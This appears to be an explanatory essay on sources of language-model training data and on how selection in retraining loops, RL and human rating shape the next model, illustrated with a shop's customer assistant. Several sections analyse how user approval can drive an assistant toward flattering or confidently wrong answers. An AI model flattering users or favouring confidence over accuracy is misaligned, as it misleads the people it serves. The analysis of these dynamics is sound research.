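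The web pages with the newest facts are also the most likely to contain model-written text. An AI-assisted page can still be useful, for example if a customer had a chatbot tidy up her account of wearing the boots for a month. The risk to variety is better documented than the risk to accuracy. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI pages were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other pages were, but they found no significant link between AI text and factual errors. They expect post-training to escape most of the contamination because it relies less on crawled text, but this would not protect a shop that fine-tunes on recent web pages. The choice of sites also matters, because in the first half of 2026 about 9% of .com pages showed signs of AI authorship, compared with about 1% of .edu and .gov pages.

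### How much human text is left

The newest estimate of the total stock of public human-written text is from June 2024. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) put it at about 300 trillion tokens, adjusted for quality and repetition, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected language models to be using all of it between 2026 and 2032, or earlier if developers trained models for unusually long. *A Stargate for Data*, in which willdepue calls for much larger efforts to collect data, still relies on the 300 trillion estimate.

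Developers can train a model on the same text more than once. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites an earlier finding that up to four passes over the same text work almost as well as training on new text, after which new text is more useful. Developers can also have a model rewrite old documents. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) summarises a study of more than a thousand models in which rephrased text alone did worse than natural text, although some mixtures of the two did better. The study didn't count the compute that rewriting takes. Rewriting may make a fact easier to learn, but it can't add a fact that is in neither the document nor the rewriting model.

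These limits mainly concern pre-training. The shop's 2,000 corrections contain perhaps 300,000 tokens, or a billionth of the estimated stock of text. Staff time will limit the shop's data long before the world's supply of text does, and no archive contains answers about the shop's vouchers.

### Environments that return results

An environment is a system in which a model can act and see what happens. The shop could build a copy of its ordering software, fill it with invented orders and ask the assistant to move a customer's voucher to a new account. A program then checks whether the balances are correct. The task, the assistant's actions and the result make one example, and the team can either train on the successful attempts or use the results as rewards in RL.

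The result carries outside information, but only about what the environment contains. If nobody has put the 14-day limit into the copied software, the assistant may still say 30 days however long it practises there. Running a program shows what it does with a given input, and a proof checker confirms that each step follows from the accepted rules and earlier steps. Neither can supply a fact about the world, though both can reveal consequences that the model had not worked out.

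An experiment can supply such a fact. The shop might send two versions of its returns instructions to different customers and count how many parcels arrive at the wrong address. But it would have to wait weeks for the parcels, while a program can run in seconds.

A pass or fail also tells a team little if it already knows what to expect. If the chance of passing is p, the average information in the result is

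```
H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)
```

A pass-or-fail result gives an average of 1 bit of information for a task that the model passes half the time, and 0.08 bits for one that it passes 1% of the time. MiMo-V2.6's engineers dropped prompts on which every attempt passed or every attempt failed, for a similar reason. A fixed collection of tasks therefore becomes less useful as the model improves, and somebody has to build harder ones.

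That work limits the supply. Forethought describes start-ups such as Mechanize that turn complex real software into training environments, where the model tries to match the original software's behaviour. Checking a result is often easier than producing it, so people can also build environments that reward better work than they could do themselves. Model output enters these environments when a language model writes the tasks or tests, or plays the customer in a simulated conversation. The environment may then reward the model's mistaken idea of what customers want.

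### Answers from other models

Copying a stronger model is usually the fastest way to get thousands of complete answers. The team sends the stronger model a set of prompts, removes answers that fail its checks and fine-tunes its own model on the rest, much as Meta did with Muse Glimmer. This adds information that the stronger model has and the weaker one lacks. If both models lack information about the shop's new returns period, the shop will get 10,000 well-written answers that give the wrong number.

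A student can also pick up a teacher's style more easily than its knowledge. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained smaller models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters liked the models' answers, but the models barely closed the gap to ChatGPT on tasks that the training examples didn't cover. The supply of examples depends on the teacher's price and its owner's terms, and several providers forbid customers to use outputs to build competing models.

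On the open web, models end up training on each other's outputs without anybody planning it. *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2026) studies companies that each have private data, publish their models' outputs, and train their next models on a mixture of their original data and everyone's outputs. For linear regression, the paper derives exactly how each company's data reaches the other companies' models.

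A small case of their model shows when this helps. Suppose shop A has training data on returns but none on gift vouchers, while shop B has data on vouchers. Each assistant's knowledge of vouchers ranges from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). In every round, both shops add the same number of answers to the shared pool, and each trains its assistant on the pool and its own original data, weighted equally. A learns about vouchers only from the pool, while B averages the pool with its own accurate voucher data.

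| Round | Shop A on vouchers | Shop B on vouchers |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

A learns about vouchers without seeing B's private data. B gets worse at first because A's uninformed answers enter the pool with the same weight as B's own, and it recovers only because it kept its original examples. If neither shop had voucher data, both would stay at 0, because exchange can only pass on knowledge that at least one participant already has.

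The same averaging also makes models more alike where their data differ for good reasons. Suppose A's customers prefer formal emails and B's prefer chatty ones, so "Dear" opens 90% of the emails in A's data and 10% of those in B's. If each shop gives its own data and the pool equal weight, the assistants use "Dear" 70% and 30% of the time after one round, and these rates don't change in later rounds. If the pool had nine tenths of the weight, the figures would be 54% and 46%. The difference between the assistants is proportional to the weight each shop gives its own data.

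Vu and colleagues found both effects together in experiments with language models. The models learned concepts missing from their own data, and they also became more alike on shared tasks. For simplicity, the formulas leave out new human data, so they describe a setting with less new information than the real world. A language model that hasn't learned about vouchers may also give a confident wrong answer instead of a neutral zero, which could do B more lasting harm than the table shows.

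### Tasks the model invents for itself

A model can also write its own exercises. Whether it learns anything new from them depends on where the answers come from, and two systems from 2025 get their answers from different sources.

In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao, Wu and colleagues had one model both propose and solve programming puzzles. A puzzle could ask for the output of a short program on a given input, an input that would produce a given output, or a program that fit a set of examples. A Python interpreter ran the code to check the answers. The model got no reward for proposing puzzles that it always or never solved. For other puzzles, the reward was higher the less often it solved them, which pushed it towards proposing hard but solvable puzzles.

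A Qwen2.5 coding model with 7 billion parameters, trained with no human-written problems beyond a trivial starting program, improved its average score on programming and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. A 3-billion-parameter model gained 5.7 points, and a 14-billion-parameter model gained 13.2. Training was one continuous RL run, so there is no breakdown of the gains by round.

*R-Zero* (2025) works without an interpreter. One copy of a model, the Challenger, writes mathematics questions, and another, the Solver, answers each several times. The most common answer becomes the training label. The Challenger's reward is highest when about half of the Solver's answers match the most common one, and the Solver then trains on questions that are neither too easy nor too hard. Over three rounds, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's average score on mathematics tests rose from 42.6 to 48.1, 48.4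 and then 49.1, so most of the gain came in the first round.

The questions became harder over these rounds, and the labels became less reliable. The share of majority answers that were correct fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. In the longer majority-vote loop that Wang, Li and colleagues ran, accuracy eventually began to fall.

Majority voting can remove occasional mistakes, but not those the model makes most of the time. If the assistant wrongly gives the returns period as 30 days in nine answers out of ten, voting produces a training set that consistently states the wrong policy. The Python interpreter avoids this problem because its results don't depend on the model's own judgment. Puzzles with a checkable result are therefore much safer when the model invents its own tasks, but they limit it to subjects where such a check exists.

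### Spending a limited budget

Examples from most of these sources take money or time to obtain, so the team has to choose which ones to get. In active learning, the team requests labels for examples where the current model is uncertain or wrong. In 1994, David Lewis and William Gale described a version of this in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*. They had people label the texts the classifier was least sure about, and on some topics needed up to 500 times fewer labels than random selection did.

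Suppose the shop can afford 100 staff-written answers. Customers ask about returns and gift vouchers equally often, and the assistant gets 98% of returns questions right but only 60% of voucher questions. Assume every 50 voucher examples halve its voucher errors, while more returns examples make no difference.

| Labels on returns / vouchers | Mistakes staff would find | Voucher errors afterwards | Errors overall |
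|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 2 | 40% | 21% |
| 50 / 50 | 21 | 20% | 11% |
| 0 / 100 | 40 | 10% | 6% |

If the team doesn't know these error rates in advance, it can sample ten answers to each question and see how much they disagree, or look for questions after which customers complained. It should also look at the 100 most uncertain questions before taking them, since they might all be the same question worded differently.

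Disagreement doesn't reveal everything the model gets wrong, though. If the returns period changed to 14 days last week and the assistant still answers 30 every time, uncertainty sampling will never pick the question because the assistant looks certain. The team could reserve ten labels for randomly chosen returns questions. If a fifth of these concern the period, there is an 89% chance that at least one of the ten will expose the error. Under the assumptions above, moving ten labels away from vouchers raises the overall error rate from 6% to 6.7%, a small increase in exchange for finding a mistake that affects one returns question in five.

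The sources differ in what they could tell the shop about such a mistake, and in how quickly.

| Source | Outside information added | Cost per example | Speed | Risk of unnoticed model text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioned writing and demonstrations | Facts, judgement and working methods | High | Days to weeks | Moderate; writers may use chatbots |
| User conversations | New questions, complaints and reactions | Low to collect, higher to review | Hours to days | High if the model's own answers enter unchecked |
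| New web text | Recent facts and opinions | Low, plus filtering | Days | High on recent commercial pages |
| Licensed archives | Specialist or older human writing | Varies with the licence | Weeks to negotiate | Low before late 2022, rising afterwards |
| Code, proof checkers and games | Consequences of fixed rules | High to build, low to run | Seconds to hours | Low if the checks are independent of the model |
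| Physical or customer experiments | New facts about the world | Usually high | Days to months | Low for measured results |
| Another model's answers | What the other model knows and this one doesn't | Low to moderate | Minutes to hours | Total by design; the other model's errors carry over |
| Self-invented tasks | Check results only; none with majority voting | Mostly computing time | Minutes to hours | Total for the questions, and for the labels too with majority voting |

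## What selection does to the next model

If the shop trains only on the 15,000 answers that customers liked, the next assistant will write more answers of that kind. One month's change may be too small to notice, but the changes compound because customers then choose among the changed assistant's answers.

### A small preference, repeated

If the next model copies the kept answers perfectly, its probability for an answer x is proportional to p_t(x) · w(x), where w(x) is again the chance that the curator keeps x. Under this reweighting rule, a curator who applies the same standard every month brings in another factor of w(x) each round:

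```
p_{t+1}(x) ∝ p_t(x) · w(x)
p_t(x)     ∝ p_0(x) · w(x)^t
```

Say 5% of the assistant's answers flatter the customer, and the curator keeps 60% of those and 50% of the rest. The odds of flattery start at 5 to 95, and each round multiplies them by 60/50, or 1.2.

| Round | Share of answers that flatter |
|---|---|
| Start | 5% |
| 1 | 5.9% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 10 | 25% |
| 20 | 67% |
| 30 | 93% |

The same arithmetic applies to good traits. If 5% of the answers to a hard question are correct, and staff keep 60% of the correct ones and 50% of the wrong ones, accuracy rises at the same rate.

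The strength of the selection depends only on the ratio between the approval rates for flattering answers and for the rest. Customers who click thumbs up on 9% of flattering answers and 7.5% of the rest push the assistant toward flattery as hard as customers who click it on 90% and 75%, so the number of approved answers is a poor guide to how strong the selection is.

The keep rate for a trait is an average over all the answers that have it. A trait nobody cares about can therefore spread because it often appears with one people like. If customers like short answers, and the assistant's short answers usually leave out the guarantee, mentions of the guarantee will become rarer every month.

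In the table, each month's kept answers replace the old training set. If the shop instead adds them to the old set, starting from an equally large set of original answers, flattery reaches only about 8% after 20 rounds, then keeps rising more and more slowly.

### The information in a choice

Suppose the assistant answers a question about the returns period four times, giving 30, 30, 21 and 14 days, and a member of staff picks the correct answer, 14 days. The staff member's choice adds a fact that the assistant's weights did not contain, even though the assistant wrote every word of the new training example.

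Choosing one of four answers provides at most log₂ 4, or 2 bits, of information, and less if the choice was predictable. Choices for last month's 200,000 questions would therefore provide at most 400,000 bits, or 50 kilobytes, about the size of an 8,000-word plain-text file. If the assistant chooses the answers using its own scores, as in sharpening, the choices add no outside information.

There is also a limit to how far one round of picking the best answer can move the model. Suppose the team scores n answers to each question and keeps the top one. For any answer, let u be the share of the old model's answers that score lower. If no two answers tie, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for a random answer, while for the best of n it has density n·u^(n−1). The divergence between the new and old distributions is therefore

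```
KL(p_{t+1}‖p_t) = ∫ n·u^(n−1) · log( n·u^(n−1) ) du
                = log n − (n − 1)/n
```

Ties make it smaller. The limit is 0.64 nats (0.92 bits) for the best of four answers and 2.43 nats (3.5 bits) for the best of 30, the most that "The Llama 3 Herd of Models" reports sampling. The limit is the same whatever the score measures.

Repeating the selection compounds its effect. If a new model learns to copy the best of every four answers perfectly, each of its answers is as good as the best of four from the original model. The best of four answers from the new model is then as good as the best of 16 from the original, and after ten rounds a single answer is as good as the best of about a million.

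### The link to reinforcement learning

Corrêa and colleagues' proof that filtered SFT moves the weights in the same direction as REINFORCE concerns a single update. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, found a matching result for the whole loop. They compared it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model π tries to earn a high reward r(x) without moving too far from the original:

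```
maximise  E_π[r(x)] − β · KL(π‖p_0)
solution: π(x) ∝ p_0(x) · e^(r(x)/β)
```

The solution follows because the objective equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence between π and that distribution. If the reward is log w(x), the solution becomes p_0(x)·w(x)^(1/β). When β = 1/t, this is the outcome of t rounds of selection.

Twenty months of the shop's mild preference for flattery thus have the same effect as RLHF with β at 0.05. In ordinary RLHF, a team sets β to limit how far the model may stray from the original, but in the loop this limit weakens every month without anyone deciding that it should. Corrêa and colleagues see a safety risk because users' choices act as an unwritten reward that may work against the model's safety training.

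They also extended their proof to training sets that keep valid answers from older models. These answers have more influence when the older model was more likely to write them than the current model is. Keeping them therefore reinforces the ones the current model is at risk of forgetting.

### Why the average score rises and variety falls

Ferbach and colleagues had image generators in mind. Midjourney, a popular one, shows four pictures for each request, and the user picks one to enlarge. The enlarged pictures then went into JourneyDB, a dataset on which others can train. In the mathematical version, the model produces K samples and a user picks sample k with probability

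```
e^(r_k) / ( e^(r_1) + … + e^(r_K) )
```

This is the Bradley-Terry formula extended from two options to K. With very many options, it gives the reweighting rule with w(x) = e^(r(x)). With few options, selection is milder because no picture can become more than K times as common in one round.

Under the reweighting rule, the average of w in the next round is

```
E_{t+1}[w] = E_t[w²] / E_t[w]
           = E_t[w] + Var_t[w] / E_t[w]
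```

The variance can't be negative, so the average never falls, and it rises fastest when answers differ most in how much people like them. In the flattery example, the average chance of being kept rises from 50.5% to 50.6% in the first round, when nearly all answers are alike. Once half of them flatter, one round raises it from 55.0% to 55.5%. Biologists know the same relation from natural selection, with fitness in place of w. For a finite K, Ferbach and colleagues prove that the rise is at least (K − 1)/K times the variance, divided by the highest possible value of w.

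Because w has a maximum, its average can't keep rising by noticeable amounts, so its variance must shrink to zero. In the end only the top-scoring outputs are left, in their original proportions to one another, so two equally popular ways of apologising would both survive. But if one stays even slightly less popular than the other, it eventually disappears. The theory assumes that all users share a single reward, which isn't true of people with conflicting tastes.

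### What real data guarantees under selection

Ferbach and colleagues also analysed a loop in which a fixed share of every training set is real data. In every later round, the average of w stays above its level in the real data, so selection still has an effect. If the generated share is below 1/K, the model also stays within a fixed distance of the real data however long the loop runs.

Suppose users pick from four pictures and a tenth of each training set is generated. Let M be the largest factor by which any picture has become more common than in the real data. One round of selection can multiply its frequency among the generated pictures by at most four, so

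```
M ≤ 0.9 + 0.1 · 4 · M
M ≤ 1.5
```

No picture becomes more than 1.5 times as common as it was in the real data. If a quarter or more of the set is generated, this argument gives no limit.

If half of every training set for the shop's assistant consists of original answers, 5% of which flatter, the share of flattering answers in the assistant's output settles at 6.1%. If only a tenth of the set is original, that share settles at 46%. As with a steady bias in copying, the more of the training set is real data (here, the original answers), the more it limits the effect of selection, and a small amount does little.

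The image experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as aeroplanes, cats and trucks. In every round, the model generated 50,000 images and simulated users kept 2,500 of them. A separate image classifier provided the reward.

Ferbach and colleagues first rewarded images that the classifier took for aeroplanes. Within ten rounds, aeroplanes had crowded out the other nine classes, as intended. In a more worrying test, they rewarded images for which the classifier was confident of its answer, whatever the class. The classifier tends to be more confident about some classes than others, and the mix of classes grew more uneven over 20 rounds even though class was not part of the reward. Average confidence rose steadily, so an engineer watching only that measure would have missed the growing imbalance.

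When real photographs made up two thirds of the training weight, the classes stayed roughly balanced, though confidence still rose for a while before levelling off. The guarantee probably doesn't cover this case, because it requires a generated share below 5% if one in 20 images was selected, as the numbers suggest. Real data may therefore protect variety better in practice than the proof guarantees, though one small dataset is weak evidence for that.

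### Five generations of planning puzzles

In the deployment study by Corrêa and colleagues, the curator was a program that checks plans. They gave Qwen3 4B, a small model that reasons at length before answering, 1,000 puzzles in each of three domains. In Blocksworld, the model had to restack up to ten blocks into a given arrangement. In Rovers, it had to direct up to five Mars vehicles to collect samples and send back results. In Sokoban, it had to push up to seven boxes into place without trapping any in a corner.

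Each generation tried every puzzle, and the checker threw out the plans that did not work. If several generations had solved the same puzzle, the researchers kept only the shortest plan, and among equally short plans the one with the least reasoning text. The kept solutions formed the next training set. The researchers also ran Blocksworld without selection.

| Puzzles solved, of 1,000 | Blocksworld | Rovers | Sokoban | Blocksworld, no selection |
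|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52 | 41 | 33 | 52 |
| Generation 1 | 110 | 131 | 58 | 71 |
| Generation 2 | 132 | 201 | 73 | 82 |
| Generation 3 | 149 | 207 | 80 | 84 |
| Generation 4 | 142 | 192 | 94 | 84 |
| Generation 5 | 154 | 206 | 97 | 79 |

Selection nearly doubled the final Blocksworld score, even though the model trained on 356 examples instead of 4,017. Corrêa and colleagues attribute the smaller gain without selection to the model better understanding the puzzle format and the instructions. They also sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which is itself a form of selection because it favors outputs the model already considers likely.

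The models were trained on the same puzzles used to measure their progress, so some of the gain could be memorisation. But simple memorisation can't explain all of it, because the fifth generation had been trained on working solutions to 356 Blocksworld puzzles and solved only 154. It also found many plans of up to 35 steps, while the original model rarely got beyond 20. In a longer run of ten generations, improvement slowed but the researchers saw no sign of collapse.

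The result also shows how far real training falls short of the reweighting rule. A checker gives every failed plan a w of 0, so a model that learned to copy the kept solutions perfectly would solve every puzzle in the training set every time. Corrêa and colleagues used a fine-tuning method that changes few of the model's weights. They write in the main text that each generation continued from the last, but in the appendix that they retrained the original model each time on all the solutions so far. If the appendix is right, the gains passed between generations only through the data.

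Earlier researchers had used this kind of loop on purpose. STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner (2022), fine-tuned a model on its own reasoning whenever that reasoning led to the right answer. For questions the model got wrong, STaR gave it the answer and had it write reasoning that led there. ReST-EM (2023) dropped this step. It sampled many solutions to each problem, kept those that passed an automatic check, fine-tuned on them and repeated the process.

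### Answers that never turn up

Nobody can select a correct answer that the model doesn't write. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N independent attempts is

```
1 − (1 − p)^N
```

| Chance per attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 92% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 23% | 64% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 2.5% | 10% |

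RL has the same limitation, because when all of the model's attempts at a problem fail, there is no success to compare them with. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model then learns nothing from the problems that could teach it most.

Researchers dispute whether RL gives a model new abilities or only makes it use its existing ones more reliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. They compared models before and after RL that used automatically checked answers, on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The RL-trained models did better on a single attempt, but the original models caught up and overtook them when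 given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead of its RL-trained version at 128 attempts.

The curves can cross if, for example, the old assistant solves each hard question one time in ten, but after RL it solves half of them nine times in ten and never solves the rest.

| Attempts | Before RL | After RL |
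|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 45% |
| 7 | 52% | 50% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 50% |

Each customer sees only one answer, so customers would be right to prefer the new assistant. But if the team samples from it for the next round, the team will have nothing to select for half of the hard questions.

Lucky guesses could have inflated the original models' scores, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind rarely solved problems. On one set of school mathematics questions, the original model had at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 they checked. They also argued that the RL models' solutions were already likely under the original model, but the evidence for this comes from only two competition problems. Training on a stronger model's solutions did widen the range of problems a model could solve, as one would expect if the models had lacked outside information.

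### Replies from 2026

Some later studies support Yue and colleagues. In *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026), Yang compared 20 published RL models with their starting models, all of which already wrote out long reasoning. He divided each gain into three parts: finishing before the length limit more often, being right more often once finished, and solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts. After subtracting problems that only the starting model solved, the third part never added more than 2.1 percentage points. Of 144 physics problems that only an RL model had solved, 3.5% held up when he resampled or read the answers. Eight failed attempts are weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem, but such a lenient test should have made new abilities easier to find.

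*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that the original model could solve, within 64 attempts, all 29 of the examined problems that it had appeared to solve only after RL. However, much longer training raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, which the paper describes as a modest but real gain in reasoning.

The opposing camp stresses that hard tasks consist of easier ones. If a model gets each step of a ten-step task right half the time, it completes the whole task about once in 1,000 attempts. If practice on shorter tasks raises its success rate on each step to 90%, it completes the whole task 35% of the time, even though no training round selected a complete solution before the steps improved. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly argues that RL builds complex reasoning that the original model lacked. Sceptics can answer that the original model did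 solve the task once in 1,000 attempts. Whether an ability counts as "new" therefore depends on how many attempts the original model is allowed.

This distinction matters in long tasks. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studied models that act, see the result and act again, for example by writing and testing code. The RL models stayed ahead however many attempts the researchers allowed, but their single steps were no better. In the same situation, the RL model made the better move in only 47% of cases in programming and 43% in a navigation game. It was better at recovering after a mistake, choosing the better move about two thirds of the time.

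Each of these moves was fairly likely under the original model, but the RL model was about e^228 times more likely to produce a whole successful run. That number exaggerates the difference in ability because it measures the probability of one exact wording, and the original model might succeed with different wording. The RL model's advantage also shrank, and sometimes reversed, when the models had only a few turns.

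Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, come closest to reducing the dispute to a calculation. They trained tiny models from scratch on invented games, which let them control exactly what a model had seen before RL. In a typical game, a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer will open it. After the key has failed twice, the hammer is more likely to work.

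When this switch appeared in 1 of 23 such decisions in the training games, nine in ten RL runs with small groups learned it. When it appeared in 1 of 232 or less often, none of 90 runs learned it, and RL made the switch even rarer. The researchers then gave the 1-in-232 case four or eight times as much training, and 15 of 20 runs learned to switch. The expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switched and won predicted whether a run would learn the switch. With about 35 such groups, a run had even odds of learning it.

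By this count, the way a team divides its attempts can matter. With a 1% chance of success per attempt, 1,024 attempts in groups of four give about ten groups with a success. The same number in groups of 256 gives fewer than four, because most of the successes share a group with others. In the experiment, one of ten runs with groups of 256 learned to switch, compared with nine of ten with groups of 4 or 16.

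The models also learned something broader than the successes they saw. In nearly every run, the model learned to switch tools for all nine pairs of obstacle and tool or for none. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one obstacle during RL, yet its tendency to switch there rose by 93 percentage points. These models had at most 85 million parameters, and the threshold of 35 is specific to this game and training method. But the experiment gives a plausible explanation for both camps' findings. RL sharpens what a model already does until rare successes become numerous enough to learn from, and repeated rounds can push the model past that point.

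Studies of models' inner workings have not settled whether RL gives models new abilities. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 internal features linked to reasoning that emerged only during RL, though these may have existed earlier and been too weak to detect. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that RL changed a model's outputs but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors. A model could still gain other skills without changing how it represents those errors.

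Outside help can make rare successes common much sooner. Cai and colleagues ran ordinary RL on five models and found that the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell by 0.5 percentage points on average. They then ran three rounds, each time picking 20 problems at or just beyond each model's limit, fine-tuning the model on a teacher's worked solutions and resuming RL. The share rose to 9.8 points above the original models' share. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a reward for each correct step took a model to over 90% accuracy on a competition problem, but somebody had to know the steps in order to reward them. If the shop's assistant gives the returns period as 14 days once in 10,000 answers, the team would need about 7,000 samples for an even chance of finding one to select, while a member of staff could write the answer in six minutes.

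## People as curators

The shop has three groups of people who could decide what its assistant trains on next. Staff who know the returns policy can check an answer and rewrite it. Hired raters can read two answers and pick the better one. Customers can click thumbs up or forward an answer to a friend. Staff can look up the order, while raters usually have only the two texts, and customers know what they wanted but may not know whether the answer was true.

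### Time, cost and agreement

Careful expert judgment is slow. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked experts to compare finished work from their own occupations, some of it by people and some by AI models. The experts read the request and the reference files, ranked the unlabelled results and justified their ranking. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time.

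How much reviewers agree depends heavily on the question they are asked. *MKA* (2026) reports near-unanimous agreement among experts who checked professional work against factual criteria, such as whether a computed value fell within a set tolerance. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a pilot study in astronomy, a non-expert and a professional annotation team labelled the same 90 items from abstracts alone. Their kappa was only 0.17, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The shop will therefore get more consistent results by asking its staff "Does this answer give the period as 14 days?" than by asking "Is this a good answer?"

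Paid raters mostly choose quickly. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project on reward models, had fewer than 20 annotators, who spent between 10 seconds and 5 minutes on each pair of answers. They labeled 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. Evaluators for *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) took just under a minute per judgment, or about six minutes if they also explained their reasoning aloud. Annotators for *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) needed seven minutes just to pick the better of two long answers to deliberately hard questions. *TaP* (2025) reports agreement of nearly 80% for human annotators on 300 samples, and gives a range of 60% to 75% for comparison.

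Raters are becoming harder to distinguish from experts as labelling companies recruit better-qualified people. Some of Scale AI's contractors have doctorates or nursing degrees, according to Fortune's *OpenAI Is Phasing Out Scale AI Work Following Startup’s Meta Deal* (2025). *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) used contractors who all had a degree in the subject they graded, paid them $35 an hour, and had three of them judge each comparison. *RAVEL* (2026) paid writing experts $10 to score nine texts, and they reached a kappa of 0.71. Some assignments pay more than $50 an hour, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*.

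At $35 an hour, judging every one of last month's 200,000 answers would cost the shop roughly the following.

| Method | Time per answer | Total hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick judgment by a rater | 57 seconds | 3,200 | $110,000 |
| Correction by staff | 6 minutes | 20,000 | $700,000 |
| Comparison of two long, difficult answers | 7 minutes | 23,300 | $815,000 |
| Comparison of professional work by experts | 1 hour | 200,000 | $7 million |

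Choosing between two long answers can thus take as long as correcting one, although the choice yields much less information.

Ratings from users cost almost nothing. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If one in a thousand rated one answer a week, they would produce 500,000 ratings, about 200 times the weekly output of the Skywork annotators. But nobody can measure agreement among users in the usual way, because each user rates answers in her own conversation, where no second person judges them. Most users also don't rate answers at all. The shop's customers gave a thumbs up to 15,000 answers, and the team can't tell whether the other 185,000 were bad or the customer just closed the window.

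### What agreement measures

Suppose one answer in each pair really is better, and each expert independently picks it with probability a. Two experts agree if both are right or both are wrong, so an agreement rate of 71% means

```
a² + (1 − a)² = 0.71
a ≈ 0.82
```

Each expert would be right 82% of the time, and a majority of three 92% of the time. This is a rough reading of the *GDPval* figure, since the experts could also call a tie, but it suggests that moderate disagreement does little harm in a retraining loop. Independent mistakes weaken the selection, but more votes cancel many of them out.

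Mistakes that raters share don't cancel out when their ratings are combined. If every rater prefers the longer answer regardless of its content, they will agree perfectly, and the assistant's answers will grow longer with each round of fine-tuning. High agreement therefore shows only that the raters apply the same standard, which may be the wrong one.

### What people bring to the loop

People know things about the world that the assistant doesn't, such as last week's change to the returns period. They also have their own purposes. A customer who needs boots for a wedding on Saturday will reject an answer that correctly promises delivery on Monday, and the team couldn't have learned why by fact-checking the answer.

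People can also notice what is missing. The experts who judged AI models' work for Patwardhan and colleagues often found that Gemini and Grok had left out promised files or failed to use the reference data. Readers notice such gaps only if they expected something to be there. An experienced shop assistant, for example, expects a warning that resoled boots need a day to dry, so she will notice if an answer omits it, even if everything in the answer is true.

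How much of this reaches the next model depends on what the person can record. If all four candidate answers leave out the warning, a correction can add it, but choosing between them can't. Marking passages falls in between. In the study of long answers, annotators who also marked passages took 455 seconds per pair instead of 419, only 9% longer. Each item yielded 10.4 training pairs on average instead of one, because every disliked passage produced another pair. Those pairs overlap heavily, so they can't contain ten times the information, but they show the model where an answer went wrong.

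### Where human judgment fails

Rating is tiring work, and tired people judge badly. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, quotes a newspaper interview with a woman who rated the output of Google's AI products through a contractor. She had to complete dozens of tasks a day, each within ten minutes, and described spirals of anxiety and panic attacks. We can't tell from one person's account how common this is, though the firm employed thousands of such workers.

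Ten minutes is also far too short to judge some work. The experts in *GDPval* needed over an hour to compare results on tasks that take a professional seven hours on average. A rater who can't check the substance has to rely on visible features such as length, polish and a confident tone. In the 2023 study of models that imitated ChatGPT, raters liked the models' answers even though the models had barely closed the gap with ChatGPT in ability.

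Suppose raters compare a correct but hesitant answer with a wrong but confident one. Raters who check the facts always choose the correct answer, and those who don't check choose the confident one 60% of the time. If 20% of raters check, the correct answer wins 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.40 = 52% of the comparisons. If tiredness reduces the share who check to 10%, the correct answer wins 46%, and the loop starts to make the assistant wrong more often and more confident.

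Some answers may not reflect any opinion at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of behavioural research in which people answered questions they had no view on, or made up a preference on the spot from cues in the wording. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings shifted by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistency was biased in particular directions, so adding more annotators would not average it out. A routine decision about data cleaning can therefore change what the loop selects for, although the shift doesn't prove that the remaining annotators were right, because removing people also changes whose values count.

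### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

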